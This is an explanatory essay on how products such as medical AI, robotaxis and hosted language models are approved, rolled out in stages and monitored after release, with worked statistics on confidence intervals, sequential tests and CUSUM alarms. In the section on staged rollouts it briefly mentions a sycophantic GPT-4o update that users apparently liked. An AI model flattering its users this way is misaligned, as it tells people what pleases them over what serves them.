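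One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The FDA gives no figures, so suppose the original version catches 90% of unstable episodes and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

The maker retrains the software and tests it on data held out from training. False alarms fall from ten a day to seven, a statistically significant drop, and measured sensitivity is 89.5%. If the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −1.4 to +0.4 points, the update passes, because even the low end is within the allowed loss. A smaller test could give the same 89.5% with a wider interval, from −2.3 to +1.3 points. The low end would then exceed the allowed loss, and the maker would have to record a failure and hold the update back.

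As an exception, the maker may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a data file was corrupted, but a maker could keep finding excuses to retest until an update passes by luck.

In this example, the allowed loss is measured from the original device, so successive updates can't each lose another two points. The FDA also recommends comparing each update with the version just before it. The plan covers only the changes it describes, so if the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise that ability without a new application.

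This flexibility leaves the maker to judge its own test results. The maker keeps the test records it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and an update can reach patients before anyone at the agency has looked at those records. If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is one device that has used its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its makers had to check that it did no worse in subgroups of patients.

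Changes and tests are harder to specify in advance for software that can produce almost any text. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before and after release.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Providers of hosted models explain their release decisions mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company policy that names dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will require if a model has them. A system card describes a particular model's tests, results, safeguards and known weaknesses. Together they cover much of what a safety case would, because the framework contains acceptance criteria and the card contains evidence. Readers often have to piece together the argument that connects the evidence to the criteria.

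OpenAI's finding in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol is typical of the evidence in such records. It supports a claim much like the one in a 510(k) application, that the new product is no worse than the old one on the same task. This comparison is useful but not enough for a release decision. If a new model breaks the rules 30% less often per conversation but people have twice as many conversations with it, the number of violations rises by 40%.

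Old requests also can't reveal dangerous new abilities, so frameworks set separate conditions for those. But conditions such as "meaningful help to an amateur" have no natural unit of measurement, so two careful reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets them. The company settles such disagreements itself and can rewrite the framework.

### When the average improves but some people are worse off

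BMW's criterion limits injuries by severity, regardless of who is injured. Suppose that, over some period, human drivers severely injure nine car occupants and one motorcyclist, while an automated system severely injures three of each. The total falls from ten to six, which is enough to pass with a safety factor of 1.5, even though the risk to motorcyclists has tripled.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that automated vehicles should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that a system that meets this standard may still be unacceptable. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone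 that way couldn't excuse it by pointing to a good average safety record.

Koopman and Widen also warn that a good average crash rate can hide a bad computer driver. New cars with automatic emergency braking may crash less than older cars without it, even when their self-driving feature makes crashes more likely. They cite an analysis in which early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, even though their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle.

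The usual argument against delaying release is that people also die because of the delay. In a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen discuss, Kalra and Groves argued for releasing automated vehicles even when they are only slightly safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Banning it would protect those pedestrians but lead to 900 more deaths overall, which is a large loss to accept for a fairer distribution of risk.

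Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call having to choose between average harm and behaviour in single events a "false choice", and their criteria include both. Measuring both is good advice, but it doesn't settle what the Safety Board should do when the two conflict.

A company can often avoid the conflict by restricting the product. If the deaths happen around school buses, it can keep its cars off those streets when the buses run and still provide most of the benefit. The decision is harder when nobody can separate the harm from the benefit.

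Koopman and Widen seem right that a release rule needs limits for particular groups and situations. But a rule that no group may be worse off would be impossible to verify before release, because small groups suffer too few crashes for a test fleet to measure. A more workable rule would require a fix or a restriction once there is good evidence of a pattern of harm, even if the average safety record is excellent.

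### Self-assessment and outside audits

A company that profits from a release has a reason to judge its own evidence favourably. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases raise this suspicion, since a company could assemble one afterwards from good results. To address this, Waymo has people who don't run the tests write the safety case, and another internal reviewer then checks it for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

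Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They concluded that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard for safety cases. This is good evidence that Waymo follows the procedure it describes, but it does not establish whether Waymo's thresholds are strict enough or whether its cars meet them.

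Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that outside assessors should examine both the process and its results. They note that internal auditors have conflicts of interest, while external ones may lack access to important data. They tried their method on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing help, and interviewed six experts. Their results suggest that the method can find problems specific to a system, but it has not yet been tested on anything like a robotaxi or a leading language model.

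With enough access, an assessor could check when the company set each target, choose test scenarios that its engineers have never seen and recalculate the results with less favourable assumptions. In the fire engine case, the assessor might find that the cars meet a stopped fire engine every 10,000 miles, twice as often as the company assumed. The same 1,880 clean approaches would then rule out only rates above one collision per 6.3 million miles, which is not enough to support the claim of less than one per 10 million.

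OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed in December 2026 to hire auditors, who would need similar access to be of much use. Even then, an auditor can usually only report that the evidence falls short, whereas the FDA can refuse to let the product onto the market.

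## What staged and limited releases reveal

A company can release a product on a small scale first and widen the release as evidence comes in. A robotaxi company can start in one district, for example, and a model provider with 1% of its users. Fewer people then face any fault that the tests missed, and the company learns how the product behaves in actual use.

### Six ways to limit a release

| Form | What happens | What the company can learn | What stays unknown |
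|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The product runs on live inputs, but its outputs affect nobody | Whether it works with current data and equipment | How people would respond to it |
| Supervised pilot | The product acts, but a trained person can step in | How often it needs help | How it would do alone |
| One place or customer group | One city or hospital uses it normally | Whether it works in ordinary use there | Whether it works elsewhere |
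| Small share of traffic | A random 1% of users, say, get the new version | Whether something has become much worse | Rare harms and slow ones |
| A/B test | Chance decides who gets the old version and who gets the new one | Whether the new version caused a difference | Anything the team didn't measure |
| Vetted users only | The provider chooses users it trusts | What skilled people can do with it | What strangers and criminals would do |

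An A/B test and a release to a small share of traffic can run on the same software, but they serve different purposes. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) explains the difference at Uber. An A/B test is meant to show whether a feature succeeds, and the team usually judges it once, at the end, by how people use the feature. A staged rollout is meant to catch regressions, so the team watches for crashes and failed logins throughout. A feature can succeed in an A/B test and still do harm, because people may like a change that is bad for them, as they apparently did in tests of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

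### Shadow mode in hospitals

A hospital in Toronto had a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. On stored images, its AUC was 0.90. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) then ran it in shadow mode, which hospitals call a silent trial. From August to December 2020, they recorded its predictions for new patients without showing doctors the results. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model classified all 523 kidneys as blocked, although 387 were not.

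The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image file format, which was JPEG in the training data and PNG in the trial. Converting the trial images to JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

That figure may slightly overstate the model's performance, since the researchers had tried several fixes on the same images. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the blocked kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others. Testing on more of the original JPEGs would not have exposed the fault.

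Shadow mode can also show that patients differ from those in the test set. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent deployment in May and June 2020, in which 10.1% of X-ray examinations were followed by deterioration within four days, compared with 20.3% in the test set. As with the chest X-ray reader, a rarer outcome means a smaller share of alarms is correct, even if the model is as accurate as before.

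The model should stay frozen during the trial, as *STEP* (2026) specifies, because otherwise the results mix several versions. Someone also has to check whether its outputs were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true.

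Benefits are harder to establish in a silent trial, because nobody acts on the software's output. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested software that examines images of lung tumours for a mutation that affects which drug a patient should get. Its AUC in a silent trial was 0.890, and the researchers estimated that it could spare the laboratory up to 43% of its rapid genetic tests. But the laboratory kept running those tests during the trial, so the trial didn't measure an actual saving. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent deployment can't directly establish that software reduces pathologists' workload.

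Shadow mode can still help after a tool goes live. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced a language-model tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. It showed the warnings to one group of clinicians and ran the tool silently for another, so it could compare how the two groups handled similar cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that many clinicians' systems were too slow for the feedback to arrive in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed and that emerged only in live use.

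*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow deployment for other high-risk uses of language models. But shadow deployment of a chat assistant tests only one reply at a time, because the user never sees the shadow reply and so never answers it. A harm that develops over 20 messages won't appear.

### Designing a stage

Before each stage, the team should decide who will be exposed, what to measure, what would stop the rollout and what would permit the next step. A plan for the scan reader might look like this, with invented figures:

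| Stage | Who is exposed | What the team measures | What stops the rollout | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode at one hospital, four weeks | Nobody | Unreadable scans, delays, agreement with biopsies | More than 1% of scans unreadable | Accuracy close to the pre-release result |
| Supervised pilot at the same hospital, three months | 5,000 patients, with a second doctor reading every scan | Tumours the first doctor missed, false alarms | The first doctor misses more tumours than before | No more than two false alarms for every real tumour |
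| Normal use at ten hospitals, one year | 100,000 patients | The same, by hospital, age group and scanner | A clear fall in accuracy at any hospital | Acceptable results at all ten |

Like acceptance criteria, the stopping conditions belong in writing before any results arrive.

Software companies can automate much of a staged release. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a new feature reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% on the fifth. At each stage, the company can widen the release, wait or turn the feature off. The simplest rule is to widen it every day unless there is an alert. A more careful rule is to wait until there is enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size. The simple rule treats the absence of an alert as a good sign, but a serious fault will often trigger no alert while few people have the feature.

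The comparison group needs to be chosen as carefully as the group that gets the new version. Two versions might be equally safe, with harm twice as common at weekends for both. If the new version gets 1% of traffic from Monday to Friday and 50% at the weekend, while the old version gets the rest, most of the new version's sessions happen at the weekend. Over the whole week, it looks about two-thirds more harmful than the old one. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues compare the new version with a control group of equal size at each stage before the last, and leave the remaining users out of the comparison.

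Averages can also mislead in staged releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives an example from Netflix, where a new version may leave the average wait for a film unchanged but make a few waits extremely long. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian therefore compare the whole distribution of waiting times. A hospital would have the same problem if a new scan reader were slightly faster on most scans but an hour late on a few urgent ones.

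### Doubling a harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000

A hypothetical chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a new version does so in 2. The provider randomly assigns users to the old or new version and counts the cases in each group.

| Sessions per version | Old version | New version | Plausible range for new rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 to 4.8 |
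| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The counts are expected averages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. With 10 cases against 20, the new version could be anywhere from slightly safer than the old one to nearly five times as dangerous, and a standard test would miss a true doubling more than half the time. If the versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time, while a gap of 100 against 200 would appear only about once in 100 million comparisons.

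A release of 100,000 or even a million sessions can easily miss a harm that happens once in a million sessions. If the new version introduces such a harm, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 sessions will contain no case, and a 37% chance that a million will contain none. If the harm already existed and the new version doubles its rate, a million sessions per version would produce about one case with the old version and two with the new. It would take 100 million sessions per version to produce about 100 cases with the old version and 200 with the new.

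A popular assistant with 100 million sessions a day can test a new version on a million sessions in one day by giving it 1% of traffic. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day would need 27 years to reach a million scans. Detection also exposes users to harm, since the million sessions with the new version include about 100 cases of dangerous advice that the old version would not have given.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

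The provider wants to stop as soon as the numbers look bad, so engineers check them every hour. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team uses it once. Each extra check makes it more likely that a gap produced by chance will seem convincing.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated trials comparing two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. Checking after every ten pupils per group produced a false alarm in 19.5% of trials by the tenth check and 37.6% by the hundredth. In theory, anyone who keeps collecting data and checking it will eventually get a false alarm, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains. Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue in engineers as well as doctors.

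A sequential test allows for repeated looks. A simple one for the chat assistant works like this. Both versions get equal traffic, so if they are equally safe, each new case is as likely to come from one as from the other. If the new version has doubled the harm, two cases in three will come from it. The team starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every case:

case from the new version: multiply by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3

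case from the old version: multiply by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

If the score reaches 20, the team stops the rollout. When the versions are equally safe, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the team checks the score.

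After 10 cases from the old version and 20 from the new one, the score is

(4/3)<sup>20</sup> × (2/3)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 5.5

so the rollout continues. If the harm really has doubled, the score will reach 20 after about 55 cases on average, or a little under 200,000 sessions per version. By then the new version will have given dangerous advice about 37 times, compared with 200 times if the team had waited for a million sessions.

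Companies use more flexible versions. Zhao and colleagues average over many possible changes, so the team doesn't have to assume that the harm has doubled. They also correct for repeat users, because several sessions with the same person are not independent evidence. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for counts of events, including errors logged during a software rollout. A score that never reaches 20 doesn't prove that the new version is safe, so Lindon and colleagues add a rule for ending the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

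None of this helps much with the most severe harms. If a robotaxi drags someone along the road, the company should pause and investigate after one case.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California law sets stages for releasing self-driving cars, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which remained in place after a revision of the rules in April 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

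California's revised rules for autonomous vehicles require a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the department may ask outside experts about the safety case.

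Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose a car that can't cope with ordinary traffic, but it shows very little about crash rates. Waymo's human baseline implies about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with five times that rate would have roughly a 40% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The safety case therefore has to supply most of the evidence.

Cruise had passed through the earlier version of these stages. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

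On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect returned it to the first stage. The DMV also said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they first met, which Cruise disputed. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

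Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At one per 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have about a 1 in 200 chance of encountering such a crash. A test stage would have had to be hundreds of times longer to be likely to reveal the problem. Requiring the vehicle to check for a trapped person before moving would have taken less effort, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

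The case also shows how much a staged release depends on honest reporting, because a regulator can't apply a stopping rule to an event it doesn't know about. The 2026 rules require companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. They also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives or the weather it drives in, which gives the agency milder options than suspension.

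### How Waymo and Tesla widened their services

Waymo usually puts its own employees in driverless cars before it opens them to the public. In Phoenix, it began giving employees driverless freeway rides in January 2024. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Employees have agreed to take part and know what to report. Changing the riders and the roads at different times also makes it easier to work out what caused a new problem.

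Waymo also considers fleet size when it reviews a release, according to Favarò and colleagues, so a release that was acceptable for 50 cars may need another review before it goes into 500. By November 2026, Waymo had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Even this slow expansion did not reveal every problem in advance, since California barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

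Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 as a supervised pilot of about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, and reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the distance at about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Many of the crashes may also be weak evidence about Tesla's driving. After Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions, Electrek (2026) concluded that most were not the company's fault.

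Tesla later moved the monitors into cars following behind, and by September 2026 it had mostly removed them, though staff could still occasionally control a car remotely. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that 620,000 of the 1 million miles came in the last six weeks. In July, Tesla had described its first 380,000 unsupervised miles as having "zero notable incidents". Dow points to at least 17 incidents in government records by May, although those records also cover cars with monitors.

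A million miles is enough for a rough look at injury crashes, because human drivers would have about four over that distance on streets like Waymo's. It is far too few for serious injuries, since only about 0.2 would be expected. The mileage also comes mostly from a few places. In July, Electrek cited estimates of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still used human drivers in February because Tesla had not applied for California's driverless permits, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

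Remote control can itself cause crashes. Electrek describes one that happened while a Tesla employee was operating the car remotely. A company that uses remote operators therefore has to test the operators, the video link and the handover of control as part of the product.

### Access for vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 selected organisations instead of the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations included large technology companies and maintainers of widely used programs, which could find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a similar tool.

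Vetted users can give a provider detailed evidence about what a model can do. Security engineers, for example, can tell a real flaw from a plausible but mistaken finding, and they can try the model on large, complicated systems. They can also report when a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

Vetted organisations can't show how often the public would misuse a model, because the provider chose them for being unlikely to misuse it. If 50 of them cause no harm in three months, the provider has learned almost nothing about how a million strangers would use the model. It needs other evidence, such as red-teaming, before a general release. The vetted release mainly gives the organisations time to fix flaws, which is useful only if they do so before attackers gain access to comparable models.

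### Why good results may not carry over

Early users are rarely typical. Employees forgive a clumsy product and report its faults, while ordinary customers may stop using it or work around it. A hospital that volunteers for a pilot may have better computers and more enthusiastic doctors than hospitals that adopt the product later. Random assignment within the pilot doesn't solve this, because both groups come from the same unusual population.

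In a supervised pilot of self-driving cars, the crash rate reflects the performance of both the car and its human monitor. If monitors prevent 19 of every 20 crashes, a fleet with one crash per million miles would have 20 without them. Companies can simulate what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator. Supervision can also become less effective as the product improves, because monitors get bored when they rarely have to act. A monitor who stays alert when the car needs help once an hour may react too late when it needs help once a month.

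Releasing a product in new places exposes it to new hazards. A self-driving car trained in Phoenix has had little exposure to trams or snow, and an AI that reads scans may have to process images from a make of scanner that its first hospital didn't own. Adding more vehicles in the same city can also create hazards. One robotaxi that stops when the traffic lights fail is a nuisance, but a hundred can block the roads for ambulances. Paoletto mentions that Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco.

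Some harms also take longer to appear than the trial lasts. A five-day rollout can show that an assistant crashes more often, but not that lonely users come to depend on it over six months. Doctors who work with a scan reader may gradually lose the skill to find tumours without it. A three-month pilot would have counted few of the interval cancers in the MASAI trial. To detect slow harms, a provider can keep a small group on the old version for longer, but that group misses any improvements, and the comparison ends when the provider retires the old version.

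### The public as test subjects

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians and cyclists around it don't choose to be exposed to the risk. Medical researchers normally need a patient's consent and an ethics committee's approval before they try an unproven treatment, while a company needs at most a permit to test a car on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's safety driver was distracted by a phone.

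Defenders of road testing argue that simulators and test tracks miss some hazards, so a company that skipped the limited release would expose everyone to them at once. This is a good argument for small stages over large ones, but it doesn't show that a particular car was ready for its first stage.

A single supervised test car is comparable to a learner driver, who is also unproven and already shares the road with the public. The comparison is weaker for a fleet, because every car running the same software can repeat the same mistake. A company testing cars may also have an incentive to hide a crash from investors, which a learner driver does not have.

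Some defenders of testing on public roads point to Waymo's injury record, which exists only because of such testing and suggests that a pedestrian is now safer near one of its cars than near a human driver. However, nobody knew this during the first million miles, when the objection was strongest. The people who took the early risk also may not benefit if the service later grows mainly in other cities.

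Elected governments can consent on the public's behalf by issuing permits. San Francisco officials, including the fire chief, objected to the August 2023 robotaxi expansion, partly because the vehicles had obstructed emergency crews. The state commission approved it by three votes to one. Residents had some representation in that decision, but the city officials, who were closest to the risk, could not stop it.

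The consent objection is probably not strong enough to rule out staged releases, since the alternatives are to release products to everyone at once or not at all. But it is a good reason to attach conditions to staged releases. A chat assistant's developer could tell users that they may get a trial version and let them refuse it, though this would make the test group slightly less typical. Pedestrians can't opt out of a robotaxi trial, so its operator owes them more. It should publish stopping conditions in advance, report promptly to an independent body, and compensate anyone the car injures without a long dispute over fault.

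## Monitoring after release: live data and incident reports

When a staged release ends, everyone gets the new version and the company loses its comparison group. It then mostly has to compare the product with its past performance, using the live data that the product and its users constantly produce and the incident reports people file when something goes wrong. Live data can reveal a decline before anyone complains. Many incidents go unreported, but the reports people do file can reveal harms the company never thought to measure.

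### Four kinds of live data

A hospital that uses the scan reader could collect all of these:

| Live data | Example | When it arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness of the scans, patients' ages | At once | Scans can change without affecting accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of scans that the software marks | At once | The share also rises when more patients are ill |
| Overrides | How often doctors reject a mark | Within hours | Doctors who trust the software too much reject too few |
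| Confirmed outcomes | Biopsy results, cancers found later | After weeks or years | Doctors follow up marked scans more often than unmarked ones |

The earliest data are the least informative about harm. For example, if the share of the software's marks that doctors reject rises from 10% to 20%, the software may have got worse, or a sceptical doctor may have joined the department.

Simple input checks are still worth having because they catch broken data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists missing values, corrupted data and wrong formats among the common causes of failure. A one-line check of the file type would have caught the image-format fault in the Toronto kidney model.

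### Three kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides drift into three kinds. Here *x* is the scan and *y* is the diagnosis.

In covariate shift, or input drift, the distribution of scans, *x*, changes but the chance of each diagnosis given the scan, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. A hospital might start scanning younger patients. In label shift, the diagnosis becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but patients who have it look the same as before.

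In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes. Suppose a new guideline tells pathologists to classify some small growths as cancer. The scans look the same as before, but the software now misses more of what doctors call cancer. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can't detect this.

Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. If patients' average age rises from 61 to 61.3, comparing 20,000 scans from before the change with 20,000 from after would probably show a statistically significant difference. Doctors wouldn't expect the software to perform worse because of it. A new scanner with sharper images would trigger a much stronger alarm, but it might improve accuracy.

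According to Naveed and colleagues, engineers often use drift as a stand-in for performance because they don't have the true outcomes. Drift is reasonable as an early warning, but an alarm shows only that something has changed, and someone then has to check whether the software is making more mistakes.

### The case for statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals now monitor AI by hand, sporadically and usually after something has gone wrong. They want formal tests with known error rates instead, and they keep the question of whether the data have changed separate from the question of whether the software has got worse. The second test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that

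performance before release − performance now > τ

where τ is the largest loss that the hospital is willing to tolerate.

Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA are said to have a plan for surveillance after release, a figure cited to show how rare monitoring is. The figure is second-hand and appears to come from a 2024 review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues, who found that 9% of the FDA's public documents described a prospective study for after release. Such a study is narrower than a surveillance plan, and a maker may monitor its product without mentioning it in those documents. The share of makers with some kind of plan is therefore probably higher than 9%, though nobody seems to know by how much.

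The performance test relies on confirmed outcomes and is weak when there are few of them. Suppose the scan reader found 90% of tumours before release and the hospital will tolerate a loss of five percentage points. Of the next 100 confirmed tumours, the software finds 80. The best estimate is a loss of ten points, but software that had lost only five would find 80 or fewer about one time in ten, so a test at the usual 5% level raises no alarm. If the software found 320 of 400, the same 80%, the test would raise an alarm. A hospital that sees no alarm after 100 tumours therefore can't conclude that performance hasn't declined.

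Averages can also hide a large decline in a small group. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% for a group with 5% of the tumours, its overall sensitivity falls by only 1.5 points. Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to look for the affected patients after each alarm, although they call finding these patients an open problem.

In their scheme, a hospital tests performance only after it has detected a change in the data. This requires fewer confirmed outcomes, which are scarce, but they acknowledge that tests for change can have little power on complicated data, which presumably includes scans. A hospital that followed this order strictly could miss a decline in performance because the first test did not detect its cause. It would be safer to continuously confirm the outcomes of a small random sample of patients.

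The proposal covers only software that makes predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores, and leaves out language models. Its main point seems right for such software. A hospital should decide in advance how large a decline matters and how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

### An alarm for missed tumours

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common alarm rule for gradual or modest declines. Suppose 10 patients a week have a tumour and the scan reader usually misses one of them. The hospital wants to know if the average rises to two. If misses follow a Poisson distribution, a week with *x* misses is 2<sup>*x*</sup>/e times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. The logarithm of that ratio is *x* ln 2 − 1, which the hospital adds to a running score each week:

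new score = max(0, old score + *x* ln 2 − 1)

A week with no misses lowers the score by 1, a week with one lowers it by 0.31, and a week with two raises it by 0.39. The hospital investigates when the score reaches 3. If the misses over eight weeks are 2, 3, 1, 2, 0, 3, 2 and 4, the score goes 0.4, 1.5, 1.2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.8, and the hospital investigates in the eighth week. If the score is at zero when the rate doubles, it takes eight weeks on average to reach 3.

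This is close to the sequential test for a staged rollout, except that the score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, two good years would push the score down to about −32. If the software then got worse, the hospital would need about 90 weeks to notice.

Because the floor keeps restarting the score, the score will eventually reach any threshold by chance and set off a false alarm. The hospital can make false alarms rarer only by accepting slower detection.

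| Alarm threshold | Average time to detect a doubling | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 to 6 weeks | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 3 years |
| 4 | 10 to 11 weeks | 8 years |

Each week of delay means about one more missed tumour. A threshold of 2 may well be best if checking an alarm takes a radiologist an afternoon, but the hospital might prefer 4 if an alarm means switching off the software and postponing appointments.

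A simpler rule is to investigate any week with five or more misses. That gives a false alarm about every five years and takes 19 weeks on average to detect a doubling. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 gives fewer false alarms and detects the doubling sooner, because it adds up runs of weeks with three or four misses, which don't trigger the simple rule. Both methods would raise an alarm immediately after a sudden collapse, such as the software missing all ten tumours in one week.

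False alarms also add up across monitors. A hospital that runs 20 such monitors for different tools and patient groups, each with a threshold of 3, would get about seven false alarms a year. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control the share of false alarms across many monitors.

### Late and missing outcomes

The eight-week figure assumes that the hospital learns about every miss in the week it happens. But the hospital may discover a missed tumour only when the patient falls ill, which is why the researchers in the MASAI trial had to wait up to two years to count interval cancers. Any such delay adds to the detection time, so if outcomes take a year to arrive, the hospital learns of the decline after about 14 months.

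Many outcomes are never confirmed. Suppose the hospital confirms only a tenth of them, chosen at random, so it learns about one patient with a tumour each week instead of ten. If it still updates the score after every ten such patients, it will update every ten weeks, and detection will take about 80 weeks. By then the software will have missed about 80 more tumours than it would have at its old miss rate. Updating every week would save some time, but detection would still take more than a year.

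Confirmed outcomes are rarely a random sample. For example, doctors usually order biopsies for patients whose scans the software has marked. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 tumours, biopsies confirm all 90, and doctors find only three of the ten it missed within a year. Its sensitivity appears to be 90 out of 93, or 97%, when it is really 90%. If the software gets worse, most of the new misses will also be among patients nobody follows up.

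The hospital can reduce this bias by having a second doctor read a random sample of unmarked scans. In a week with about 1,000 scans and 10 tumours, one of them missed, some 890 scans go unmarked. Checking a tenth of these adds 89 readings a week and finds, at best, one missed tumour every ten weeks. The work is tedious, and a hospital that bought the software to save radiologists' time may be reluctant to pay for it.

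### Monitoring conversations with a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can see what users write and how the model replies, but rarely what happens afterwards. If a chat assistant tells someone with heart attack symptoms to rest, the provider sees the advice but not whether the person went to hospital. The provider therefore counts dangerous replies rather than injuries. Typically, an automated classifier scans every conversation it is allowed to, people review a sample, and users can report bad answers.

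The classifier's mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them. If the classifier catches 80% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, about 1,000 of the 1,080 conversations it flags each day are harmless.

| | Real cases flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
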